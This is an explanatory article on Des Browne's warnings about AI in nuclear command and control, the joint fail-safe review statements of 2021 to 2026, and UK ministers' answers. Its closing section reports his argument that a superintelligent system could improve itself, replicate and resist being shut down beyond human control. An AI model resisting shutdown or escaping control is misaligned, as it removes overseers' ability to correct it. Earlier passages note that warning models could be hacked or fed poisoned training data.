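# Des Browne on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

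## Des Browne and the systems he warns about

Des Browne, the UK's Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008, helps to lead three of the five organisations that warned in February 2026 that building artificial intelligence (AI) into attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. The warning is one sentence in the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon* (2026), a joint statement to presidents, prime ministers, parliamentarians and the public. It does not explain how AI would raise the danger in any of these functions. The functions are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces.

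Browne was a Labour MP from 1997 to 2010 and served as Defence Secretary from 5 May 2006 to 3 October 2008, first under Tony Blair and then under Gordon Brown. He joined the House of Lords in July 2010 as Lord Browne of Ladyton and retired with effect from 23 February 2026, according to the House of Lords' *Retirement of a Member* (2026). In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an article published in 2026 by the London defence think tank RUSI, he writes that learning in government how destructive a nuclear war would be impressed on him that nuclear powers have a duty to avoid one.

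Since leaving office, he has worked on nuclear risk largely through organisations. He has been vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, since 2014, according to *Ask an Expert* (2017), an interview with him on nuclear cyber security by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. RUSI's profile *Lord Des Browne* also lists him as co-founder and chair of the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based network of European political, military and diplomatic figures. It lists him too as an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans across every domain. In 2023 he sat on the Lords select committee on AI in weapon systems.

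The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG) is the body most closely tied to the warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes it as an independent, informal initiative of about 50 former senior officials and experts. Browne convenes it with the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger, the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, the former US senator Sam Nunn and Christine Wormuth, who runs NTI. The EASLG, NTI, the ELN, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the Grandview Institution in Beijing all signed the February 2026 statement. Some people belong to more than one of these organizations, so the five endorsements are not fully independent.

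### The chain from sensor to launch order

States keep most details of NC3 secret, and each builds its own version to suit its forces and doctrine. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a policy brief that the ELN republished, Saltini (2025) accepts that some speculation about AI in these systems is unavoidable. Browne met the same secrecy as a parliamentarian, and in one of his last Lords speeches, recorded on TheyWorkForYou, he complained that ministers routinely refuse to answer questions about nuclear weapons.

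In outline, the chain has six steps. Sensors detect a possible attack, analysts assess whether it is real, officers brief the leader, and the leader decides. The system then authenticates the order by checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it, and communications links transmit it to the forces.

Computers have been part of this chain since the Cold War, so a warning about automation in general would be decades late. The older software was rule-based, meaning engineers specified in advance what it should do in given conditions. Such software handles predictable inputs well but does badly in situations its rules don't cover. Cold War states used it to plan the logistics of launch orders and to target and guide missiles. They also partly automated early warning, the satellites, radars and analysis used to detect a possible missile attack and assess whether it is real, but humans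 in the chain of command judged the output.

A machine-learning program picks up correlations from training data instead of following rules written by people. Deep learning, the branch behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does this through layers of artificial neurons with billions or trillions of adjustable values. Saltini lists four weaknesses of these models. They can give false outputs with complete confidence, as when an image-recognition model detects an object that is not there. Their builders cannot fully trace how an input led to an output. Attackers can tamper with them in ways that older platforms do not allow. They may also behave in ways that do not match the values of the people using them. Engineers investigating a false alarm from a rule-based program can look for the faulty rule, but a deep-learning model may have no single fault to find. Writing in February 2025, Saltini expected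 that further progress might remove some of these limits and bring new risks that nobody could yet predict.

For detection, machine learning could search satellite images for signs that a state is preparing to launch, identify objects in sensor data and help to guide the sensors. Saltini sees an apparent consensus in favour of such uses among the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-armed: China, France, Russia, the UK and the US. This is evidence of intent, but it does not establish that any of the five has a working system. The brief also reports a shortage of official documents, even from the US, the most open of the five.

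AI's ability to interpret sensor data makes it both attractive and dangerous for assessing threats. As sensors produce more data, software could vet possible launches before anyone alerts a leader, or distinguish one type of attack from another. But it might also mistake a harmless signal for a missile, or miss a real one. The use of rule-based automation in early warning is documented, and governments are probably considering using deep learning to vet launches.

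The best-documented plans concern the briefing. General Anthony Cotton, as commander of US Strategic Command, said that the US was considering all possible technologies for modernising NC3. According to Saltini, Cotton expected AI to automate the collection and processing of data and speed up data sharing with allies. He also insisted, in her account, on keeping a human in the loop, which here means that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI could also merge the output of many sensors into one live picture, or compare possible responses to a threat. An officer who passes on such a comparison may be unable to tell the leader why the software ranked one response above another.

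The evidence for Russia and China is less specific. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that, according to open sources, both seemed to be rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear, conventional and dual-use command systems. Johnson named no particular system, so his remark supports a general trend but doesn't show which parts of these systems AI has reached.

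As far as public evidence shows, no machine yet makes the launch decision itself, although Johnson said that several states had discussed and experimented with autonomous launch. Christopher King of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the other witness that day, warned against "dead hands", systems that would launch without a fresh order from a leader. Governments have mostly rejected the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi as a sign of growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. Russia had issued no similar statement when Saltini wrote, though Russian experts broadly agreed that people should make the decision.

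Uses of machine learning in authentication and transmission are best treated as hypothetical. It might in principle detect an intruder on a network or choose a surviving route for a message, but the official remarks that Saltini quotes are about gathering, processing and sharing information.

AI can also affect the chain from outside. King told the committee that an attacker might use it to hack early-warning systems or feed them fabricated data, making a state believe a nuclear strike was under way. A leader who then feared losing the country's weapons might use them first. After raising AI, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group and its partners warned that adversaries, including non-state groups, can now mount cyberattacks that could disrupt command and warning systems. Some military AI outside the chain also affects it, since an intelligence system that no one counts as part of NC3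 may supply the information analysts see.

Some nuclear uses of AI do not carry this kind of risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a paper on the whole nuclear enterprise, from the weapons to the submarines and aircraft that carry them, lists predictive maintenance among the areas where AI can improve efficiency. A wrong forecast about a worn pump is a nuisance, but it would not lead a president to believe that missiles are on their way. The February 2026 warning covers only the steps from detection to decision.

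### Decision time, automation bias and inadvertent escalation

Arguments about those links depend on three ideas. The first is decision time, the minutes a leader has between a credible warning and the last moment at which an order can take effect before impact. Johnson told the committee this was around 30 minutes for a Russian intercontinental missile and as little as 15 for one from a submarine, but those figures are close to the whole flight time, and detection, assessment and transmission take up part of it. Faster processing could give the leader more time, which is one reason armed forces want AI in nuclear command and control.

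Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. For example, an officer might see nothing unusual on the radar but still pass on an alarm because the software rated it as near certain. Trusting a machine too little can also distort a decision, and either error can occur even when the software works as designed.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when deliberate steps make a conflict more severe, possibly to the point of nuclear use, without anyone intending that result. For example, a government might move its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them. If the other side's software classifies the movement as preparation for launch, that side's response could escalate the conflict.

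### Whose words they are

Much of the argument about AI in NC3 that people associate with Browne comes from documents that have several signatories or none. Only his speeches, his questions to ministers and the articles he wrote alone are evidence of his own views and reasoning.

It is fair to say that Browne endorsed the wording of a joint text, but not that he chose it. In *Reversing the slide to nuclear war*, Andreasen and Browne (2025) state that the development of cyber threats and AI has compounded the risk of nuclear disaster. This point takes up half a sentence in an article about a longer statement with 64 signatories. The February 2026 text is less directly attributable to him because its heading lists organisations rather than people.

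The select committee went further than either. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, it wanted the Government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in NC3. The February 2026 statement calls for nuclear-armed states to strengthen their own safeguards, but not for a ban. Browne was a member of the committee, but its findings are collective, so they do not show how strongly any one member held them.

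The work of organisations Browne helps to lead is even weaker evidence of his views. The European Leadership Network (ELN) has run a project on new technologies and nuclear decision-making since 2020, described in its *Nuclear and New Technologies*, and its analysts have written about AI in far more technical detail than Browne, its chair. According to a notice beneath the article by Andreasen and Browne, the ELN as an institution holds no formal policy positions, and opinions belong to their authors. Saltini's brief, for example, began as a paper for an EU-funded consortium of think tanks and was reissued by the ELN, but its analysis of NC3 is Saltini's own.

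On his own, Browne has said a good deal about military AI, mostly about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), he declared a consultancy with NTI and mentioned its new collaboration with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He then called for international negotiations to keep humans in control of the decision to use lethal force. The speech touches on the nuclear question once, when he says most experts believe that the unregulated deployment of autonomous weapons could increase the risk of uncontrolled escalation in a crisis between major powers. He also pressed for a full Lords inquiry into military AI, and five years later he was a member of one.

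His later speeches addressed related subjects. In the House of Lords' *Queen's Speech Debate* (2022), three months into the war in Ukraine, he argued that facial recognition software already used there to identify the dead could become part of systems that direct lethal force. In the House of Lords' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), he called AI a potentially existential risk, comparable to climate change, and asked how ministers could know what the public would tolerate in AI-enabled weapons when they had never consulted it. The committee had made its recommendation on NC3 by the time of the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), but Browne, short of time, chose to speak about the Government's failure to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons.

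The argument about autonomous weapons applies only partly to NC3. Critics object to a drone that picks its own target because no person decided to kill. A person does decide when software helps to assess a missile warning, but relies on information and advice that a machine has shaped. Requiring human control of the weapon does little to address that influence.

Browne does not explain decision time or automation bias in his own words in any of these four speeches, or in his 2026 article for RUSI, which is about superintelligence. He had heard at least one of these subjects discussed, since the June 2023 transcript lists him among the members present when Johnson and King spoke about compressed decision-making. The transcript shows no question from him.

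Browne's closest link to the idea of increasing decision time is his earlier work on cyberattack. He wrote the foreword to Andrew Futter's *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), a book on cyber threats to nuclear weapons. With Moniz and Nunn, he also co-chaired a study group that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set up in 2016 to look for cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear weapons systems, beginning with those of the US. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote the analysis in the group's report, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (2018). The three co-chairs wrote in its foreword that cyber threats were growing at a breathtaking rate and that governments were failing to keep pace. The group worked through four scenarios, which, according to NTI, led it to recommend that governments develop options to increase decision time as a safeguard against cyberattack.

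## The joint calls for nuclear fail-safe reviews, 2021 to 2026

The report of the cyber study group that Browne co-chaired contributed to a longer campaign to persuade nuclear-armed states to inspect their own systems for ways they could fail. In March 2020 Sam Nunn proposed that every nuclear-armed state carry out a "fail-safe review", an internal examination of its nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The European Leadership Network (ELN) traces the idea to the study group's report, a second NTI report on digital technology in US nuclear modernisation, and a US government review, completed in 1992, that Nunn initiated as a senator.

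### How AI entered the statements

The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG) took up the proposal in a statement in June 2021, shortly before a series of summits between Western leaders and a US-Russian presidential summit. The statement's conveners were Browne, Ischinger, Moniz, Nunn and the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *US-European-Russian EASLG Members Issue Recommendations for Strategic Stability*, it had 45 signatories from 13 Euro-Atlantic countries, and the conveners sent it to more than 30 leaders, ministers and senior officials. Fail-safe reviews were the fourth of its eight steps. The signatories wanted each nuclear-weapon state to strengthen its safeguards against cyber threats and accidental or unauthorised use, and to look for ways to give leaders more warning and decision time. The European Leadership Network's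 summary lists cyber and hypersonic capabilities as the technologies that could shorten decision time and does not mention AI.

In February 2023, nearly a year into the war in Ukraine, the group published a separate statement on the idea, *Advancing Global Nuclear "Fail-Safe"*. The same five people were the conveners, and NTI's *Statement by the EASLG* lists another 34 signatories from 12 countries. They feared that a leader might use nuclear weapons because of faulty judgement or a false warning, and that cyberattacks might disrupt command or warning systems, but they did not mention AI. They asked the other nuclear-weapon states to follow the US, which had just begun a review, and suggested that the five recognised by the NPT share their results in their talks as a group. They also hoped that reviews would lead to joint measures, such as longer warning and decision times and a ban on cyberattacks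 against nuclear command systems.

AI first appears a year later, in *Shrinking the Zone of Confrontation and Competition* (2024), which lists 50 names from 15 countries. The paper sets out seven principles for rebuilding security in Europe and does not ask for fail-safe reviews. One principle reuses the 2021 sentence about technologies that "can dangerously compress decision time" and adds AI to the technologies it names. Of the group's five statements discussed here, only this one connects AI to decision time.

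In *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (February 2025), the group argued that every nuclear-armed state should urgently carry out its own fail-safe review, because arms control talks had become harder while cyber threats and AI had compounded the risk. The other two steps were to keep the moratorium on nuclear test explosions and to reaffirm the principles that govern the use of outer space. Browne, Ischinger, Moniz and Nunn were the conveners. The 64 signatories, from 21 countries that now included some in the Asia-Pacific, asked the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to commit publicly to fail-safe reviews before the NPT Review Conference of 2026. The half-sentence on AI in Andreasen and Browne's commentary later that month comes almost word for word from this statement.

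The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's February 2026 appeal was the first of these calls to mention AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making. Its opening draws heavily on the 2023 statement, with a new sentence on AI between older points about a terrible decision in a crisis and about cyberattacks. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's press release, *At Munich Security Conference, Disarmament Advocates Urge Measures*, comes closest to explaining how AI could raise the risk. It adds that AI could make nuclear use more likely "based on false or incomplete information", a phrase that does not appear in the appeal.

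Andreasen (2026) counts 75 signatories from 21 countries. They include a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former Pakistani army chief and a former UK chief of defence staff.

The group's requests became weaker as its statements became more specific about AI. In 2021 and 2023 it called on states to conduct reviews. In 2026 it called on them to strengthen their safeguards, a process that "could include" reviews, and said that the five should "consider" a joint statement supporting fail-safe. The group did not ask for more decision time in either its 2025 or its 2026 statement. The series is therefore better evidence of growing concern about AI than of a developed argument about how AI affects a leader's choices.

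The conveners also changed. Ivanov's name is on the 2021 and 2023 statements but not on those from 2024 onwards. The Russian International Affairs Council, which he headed and which helped to release the 2023 statement, is not among the organisations behind the 2026 appeal. There is no explanation for these absences in any of the statements. China's Grandview Institution joined in 2026, and its president, Ren Libo, signed. The only 2026 signatory listed under Russia is an independent researcher who is also listed under Greece, so no former Russian official signed the appeal.

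### What a review examines

The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering. In the ELN policy brief *Guarding the unthinkable*, Berghofer (2025) cites a 1958 US Air Force memorandum as one of the first uses of the term in nuclear operations. Bombers on alert could take off at once but would not continue to their targets without a specific order. If the order did not arrive, the mission would fail without anyone dropping a bomb. Berghofer, who signed the 2026 appeal, distinguishes such safeguards from a fail-safe review, which checks whether they still work as threats change. A review can cover equipment, communications and the people assigned to the nuclear mission.

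Failing safely is harder to define for a warning system than for a bomber. A bomber can turn back without doing harm, but a sensor network that stops reporting could miss a real attack. The US committee that carried out the first review had to assess both whether the command system prevented unauthorised use and whether it would carry out an authorised order reliably and in time.

None of the group's statements describes how a review would assess an AI component, so the following example is only an illustration. Suppose a state uses a machine-learning model to determine whether a flash of heat detected by a satellite is a missile launch. Reviewers would first trace where the model's output goes, because a wrong score can do less damage if only an analyst sees it than if it also raises the alert level of the forces. They would then list the ways the model could fail, such as raising a false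 alarm, missing a launch or responding to data that an attacker has altered, and test it on examples of each. The tests should include past false alarms and types of launch that were absent from the training data.

Reviewers would next decide what should happen when the model fails. If it lost a sensor feed, or indicated a launch that radar data did not support, the system could mark the warning as unconfirmed and send the raw data to human analysts. Reviewers would also need to check that the confirming source was independent, because radar and satellite data do not corroborate each other if the same model interpreted both.

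In the last part of the review, reviewers could measure automation bias directly by running exercises in which they show officers outputs that the reviewers know are wrong and count how often the officers pass them on. They could also time the whole process to find out whether faster software gives the leader more time or whether the procedures around it use up the time saved.

Even a thorough review of this kind would leave some doubt. No state has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so tests would have to rely on simulations and peacetime launches. Retraining can also change a model's errors, so a review would go out of date faster than a review of rule-based software.

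### What the US has made public

Berghofer knows of comprehensive reviews in only one of the nine nuclear-armed states, the US. An independent federal committee conducted the first between 1990 and 1992 under Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, and Congress received a classified briefing on the results. Public references to the review are scarce, but Berghofer says it led the US Navy to add coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines in the late 1990s.

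Congress ordered the second review in December 2021, in the defence authorisation act for 2022. The act required the defence secretary to have independent reviewers examine the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and their supporting systems. Congress cited new threats in the "cyber, space, and information warfare domains", a list that omits AI. According to the European Leadership Network, the review ended in 2024. By October 2025 the Trump administration had made no public statement about it, and Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed on the findings. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers looked at AI, or whether the government has changed anything as a result. In 2025 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group held the review up as an example to other states, although it shows only that a government can complete such a review.

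Berghofer thinks France and the UK probably have strong safeguards, though neither uses the term "fail-safe" systematically. France's defence code sets out its system, which separates the people who keep the weapons secure from those who would carry out an order to use them. The UK has no equivalent document, and its ministers declined to commit to a US-style review when Browne asked about one in 2023.

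### The dialogues and the 2026 Review Conference

The organisations behind the appeal also tried to interest other nuclear-armed states in the idea. From May 2024, with support from NTI, the European Leadership Network (ELN) held workshops with partners in France and the UK, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network did the same with partners in China, India and Pakistan. Each workshop produced an agreed summary. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group called the workshops "senior dialogues with nuclear-armed states", but the ELN described the partners as non-governmental, so the summaries committed no government to anything. The list of countries does not include Russia, Israel or North Korea.

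The clearest test of official interest was the NPT Review Conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. The February appeal had asked the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to consider a joint statement on fail-safe in connection with the conference, but there is no sign that they made one. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) does not mention one. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), which criticises the five states' conduct at the conference, does not mention one either. Sethi had signed the appeal and would have had good reason to report a joint statement.

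The conference as a whole did not adopt an outcome document, so it agreed nothing about AI either. Early drafts had covered AI. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared the drafts and found that the second revision called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons and for measures to reduce the risks from AI. The third revision, which the conference president circulated on 21 May, replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. The fourth and last revision kept similar wording.

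It matters who wanted the language removed, because the appeal depended on the cooperation of all five. The evidence supports a Russian objection better than a common position among them. Sethi and Samudra report that Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement all backed some version of the language on human control, while Russia called it unnecessary. They conclude from the deletion that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip, but Russia's is the only objection they describe. InDepthNews also reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts.

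The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, but AI was not the cause. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said that a very important reason for the impasse was a paragraph stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

States that reject nuclear weapons have since been more direct. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that on 4 December the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

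### A review that other states cannot check

The signatories' main argument for fail-safe reviews is that they need no negotiation, treaty or verification. The 2025 statement went further and left each state to decide whether to share its results. Governments can therefore conduct reviews even when they are barely talking to each other. A review can also make other countries safer. If Russia corrected a fault in its warning software, the US would benefit even if no one in Washington found out.

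But an unpublished review does little to reassure anyone. In a crisis, a government worried that its rival's software might misread a troop movement cannot tell whether the rival has tested for that error. A government could also announce that it had completed a review while ignoring the findings, or use the announcement to defend an AI system that the reviewers had criticised. A review by one state is also poorly suited to identifying the risk of inadvertent escalation, which depends on how two states' systems and decisions affect each other.

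The signatories reply that reviews can be a first step. In 2023 they suggested that the five share results and move on to joint measures, and in 2026 they argued that stronger national safeguards could "motivate and inform" new arms control talks. The first US review shows that a largely secret process can produce a real safeguard. The hope that one state's review will lead to cooperation has less support, because the five passed up the chance to make a joint statement more than a year after the second US review ended.

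Berghofer accepts that Russia and China might not respond to greater openness from the US, Britain and France. She responds that states should publish, without revealing secrets, who checks their safeguards and how, as France already does to some extent. She proposes that all five countries start more modestly with a dialogue on terminology, which could produce a glossary, because "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian.

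## His questions to ministers and his call to prohibit superintelligence

On 6 March 2023, Browne asked ministers in the House of Lords what they made of the US plan for an independent fail-safe review of its nuclear weapons, its NC3 and its systems for detecting and assessing an attack, and whether the UK would carry out a similar one. The month before, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group had urged other states to follow the US. Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) has the full exchange.

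Baroness Goldie, a Conservative defence minister, would not comment on American plans. She said the Government had absolute confidence in the UK's deterrent but would not, for reasons of national security, discuss in detail how it assured itself of the deterrent's safety, security and reliability.

Browne then raised a speech that Leo Docherty, the minister for Europe, had given to the UN Conference on Disarmament the week before. Docherty had promised transparency and concrete initiatives to reduce the risk of nuclear use but had not mentioned the US review, which Browne thought was exactly that kind of initiative. Browne argued that all nuclear-armed states faced the same risks, so at least the UK and France should commission reviews too. He asked whether the Prime Minister would raise this with President Macron that Friday.

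Goldie did not say. She described the UK's existing system as very robust and mentioned the regulation of nuclear activity, a programme for monitoring the condition of the weapons, and a trials facility that the UK and France run jointly under a 2010 treaty. Her answer did not specifically address early warning or NC3, two of the three subjects of his question.

Browne had spoken of cyber threats but not of AI. Lord Reid of Cardowan, his predecessor as Defence Secretary, raised AI and said that human override had averted potentially catastrophic nuclear use on several occasions. He worried less about the engineering safety of any one system than about the growing complexity of the links between systems and the military's increasing reliance on AI, which he thought were reducing people's ability to intervene. He asked for an assurance that ministers were giving the highest priority to protecting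 human decision-making.

In reply, Goldie promised that "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", the UK would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. She added that the UK strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. Goldie's pledge established who holds the authority, but it did not answer Reid's question about whether complexity might weaken human judgement in practice.

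Other peers also asked about the review. Lord Kamall, a Conservative, asked how the UK would learn from the American findings, and Goldie said the UK was always willing to look at what other nations did. Baroness Jolly, a Liberal Democrat, asked for a timescale for a British review, and Goldie repeated that the existing structure was robust. Lord Coaker, then in opposition for Labour, asked what part the UK was playing in the American review. Two years later, he was a defence minister and declined to answer questions.

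### The committee's recommendation and the Government's reply

In June 2023, Christopher King warned the Lords committee on which Browne sat against automatic launch. He acknowledged an argument that delegating the decision in advance might strengthen deterrence for a time, but thought it would ultimately make accidental or mistaken use more likely, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

*Proceed with Caution*, the committee's report of 1 December 2023, called for an international ban on AI in NC3, which went much further than opposing automatic launch. The committee's summary, published by UK Parliament, gives three ways an AI tool could lead to catastrophe: someone could hack it, someone could tamper with its training data, or its users could take its outputs as fact when they are only statistical correlations. All three could happen with a person still making the launch decision,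 which helps to explain why the committee wanted the ban to cover the whole of NC3. But the recommendation does not define AI, and a negotiator would need to know whether it covered older rule-based software.

Ministers replied in February 2024 in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). They stated plainly whether they agreed with other recommendations, but they neither explicitly accepted nor rejected this one. They repeated the pledge of human political control, said the UK was encouraging other nuclear states to match it, and promised to promote international dialogue on the strategic risks of AI. They did not commit to seeking a prohibition, so in effect they rejected the recommendation. The words "regardless of any use of AI" also leave room for the technology the committee wanted to exclude.

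Ministers were more open about why they would not adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, the subject Browne chose to speak on when the Lords debated the report in April 2024. The Ministry of Defence argued that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and that this would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. A ban might even cover weapons that could act autonomously but whose operators prevented them from doing so. The same dislike of bans may explain the reply on NC3, though ministers gave no reason there. Closing the April debate, the Earl of Minto said the Government had agreed with the committee's advice to proceed with caution.

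### The official position since 2025

The change of government in July 2024 made little difference to ministers' answers. In February 2025 Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked what work was under way on integrating AI into NC3, who was doing it, and whether the Government had commissioned research to identify and manage high-risk uses. Coaker replied in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that only the Prime Minister could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that by long-standing policy ministers did not discuss detailed matters of nuclear command and control. He did disclose that research on the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way, and repeated Goldie's pledge almost word for word.

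The UK Defence Journal's headline, *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, made this sound like a technical restriction. Coaker had neither confirmed nor ruled out the use of AI in warning, communications or any other part of NC3, so his answer is consistent with a system that contains no machine learning or one in which a model helps to assess every alarm.

A question in February 2026 produced no more detail. It concerned safeguards for AI in the continuous at-sea deterrent, the practice of always keeping a missile submarine on patrol. Luke Pollard, another defence minister, answered on 2 March, in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), that human political control would continue regardless of "any potential application" of AI, and that saying more would prejudice the capability, security and effectiveness of the armed forces. He had given the ministry's position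 in nearly identical words in May 2025.

The UK has said more at the United Nations, where it had to explain a vote. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The UK voted against, as did the US, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. On the same day the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, and the UK neither opposed it nor abstained.

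In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered in October on behalf of France, the UK and the US, the three governments objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. But they restated a commitment to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" appears to cover the assessment of a warning and the briefing of a leader, whereas the formula that ministers use in Parliament refers only to political control of the weapons. In their parliamentary answers, ministers have not set out which actions count as critical, or how much involvement is enough.

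The resolution also urged the nuclear-armed states to publish national policies affirming human control over NC3, as Mennesson and Harjani note in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary for the Singapore research institute RSIS. The UK already has a one-sentence public commitment. A policy explaining how the Government applies it would give Parliament more detail than ministers have been willing to provide.

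### Secrecy and disclosure

Browne complained about this reticence on 4 February 2026, less than three weeks before he retired, during a Lords debate on the Prime Minister's visit to China and Japan. He said ministers often used the phrase "for obvious reasons" to refuse nuclear questions (Hansard, *China and Japan Debate*, 2026). But two days earlier Keir Starmer had told the Commons that he and President Xi had discussed reducing nuclear risk. Browne added that the UK and the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states had publicly affirmed in 2022 that they intended to maintain and strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, and that the UK had reaffirmed this in 2024. He asked for a parliamentary debate on the issue and called his request wholly altruistic, because he would no longer be there to take part.

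Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House, spoke warmly of him and said the Government would increase its efforts to work with China on proliferation and strategic stability. She promised only to pass on his request, and neither of them mentioned AI.

There is a serious case for secrecy, although ministers seldom make it. An attacker who knew which sensors fed a warning model, or what data its builders had trained it on, would have a better chance of deceiving it. The committee's worries about hacking and corrupted training data are therefore reasons to keep some details hidden. An enemy unsure how orders reach a submarine would also find it harder to plan to block them. Ministers can add that information kept from the public can still be scrutinised. In a July 2026 answer on the security of the deterrent (UK Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2026), the Government withheld details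 but pointed to oversight by an independent regulator.

In 2023 Browne asked whether the UK would hold a review, and in 2026 he asked for a debate. He was not asking for technical details. The US review is a better precedent for him than Starmer's remark about Xi, because the US made the review's purpose public, though not its findings, while Starmer disclosed little more than that a conversation had taken place. Lord West's question is harder to answer safely, since a full reply would have named the teams working on AI in NC3.

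Lord Trefgarne, a Conservative, had suggested during the 2023 exchange that such sensitive matters were better handled in private. The Lords committee accepted that some information was too sensitive to publish but warned that ministers must not use secrecy to "sidestep accountability". The Government replied that it had given the committee closed briefings and would share suitable information on classified programmes with Parliament through appropriate mechanisms.

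The Government has since agreed to seek a Commons committee, appointed by the Prime Minister, to examine spending and programmes across the nuclear enterprise, according to a letter of 5 June 2026 published by UK Parliament (2026). The committee could let a few MPs see what the UK is buying for NC3, if its tightly defined remit extends that far. It would do less for the Lords, where Browne, Reid and West asked their questions, because it is not planned to have powers to share information with others, according to a second letter dated 25 June and also published by UK Parliament (2026).

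### From nuclear weapons to superintelligence

In his last weeks in the Lords, Browne also asked about superintelligent AI. In an exchange on 26 January 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he told Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, that a lack of regulation can hold back innovation when everyone expects tighter rules later. Some of the people building advanced AI had repeatedly asked for more control. He asked her to assure him that the existing regulatory structures were adequate. Lloyd agreed that regulators needed the capacity to keep up with the technology and pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but she did not say that the current structures were adequate.

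That question was about regulation, but in his RUSI article, written as he retired, Browne called for prohibition. This is also the policy of ControlAI, the campaign group he advises, a role he does not mention in the article. In 2025 he had already signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is widespread public consent and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The other signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures.

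Browne bases the argument on his experience with nuclear weapons. He long believed nuclear war was the most dangerous threat facing humanity, and he now considers superintelligence a threat of similar scale. He writes that the world has only just avoided catastrophe in the eighty years since the first nuclear test, through statecraft and luck, even with these weapons firmly under human command. He doubts the world would be as lucky with a technology beyond human control.

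He then distinguishes a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument, from a superintelligent system, which would be an agent. A nuclear weapon is enormously destructive, but it cannot improve itself, replicate itself or resist being shut down. Browne expects a superintelligent system to be capable of all three, so whoever built one would in effect hand control of the most powerful weapon in history to the weapon itself.

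Browne draws a comparison with the Trinity test of 1945. Some of the scientists involved had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne writes that leading AI scientists are warning that there is no technical means in sight of controlling AI more intelligent than people, and that they are not reporting a comparable calculation.

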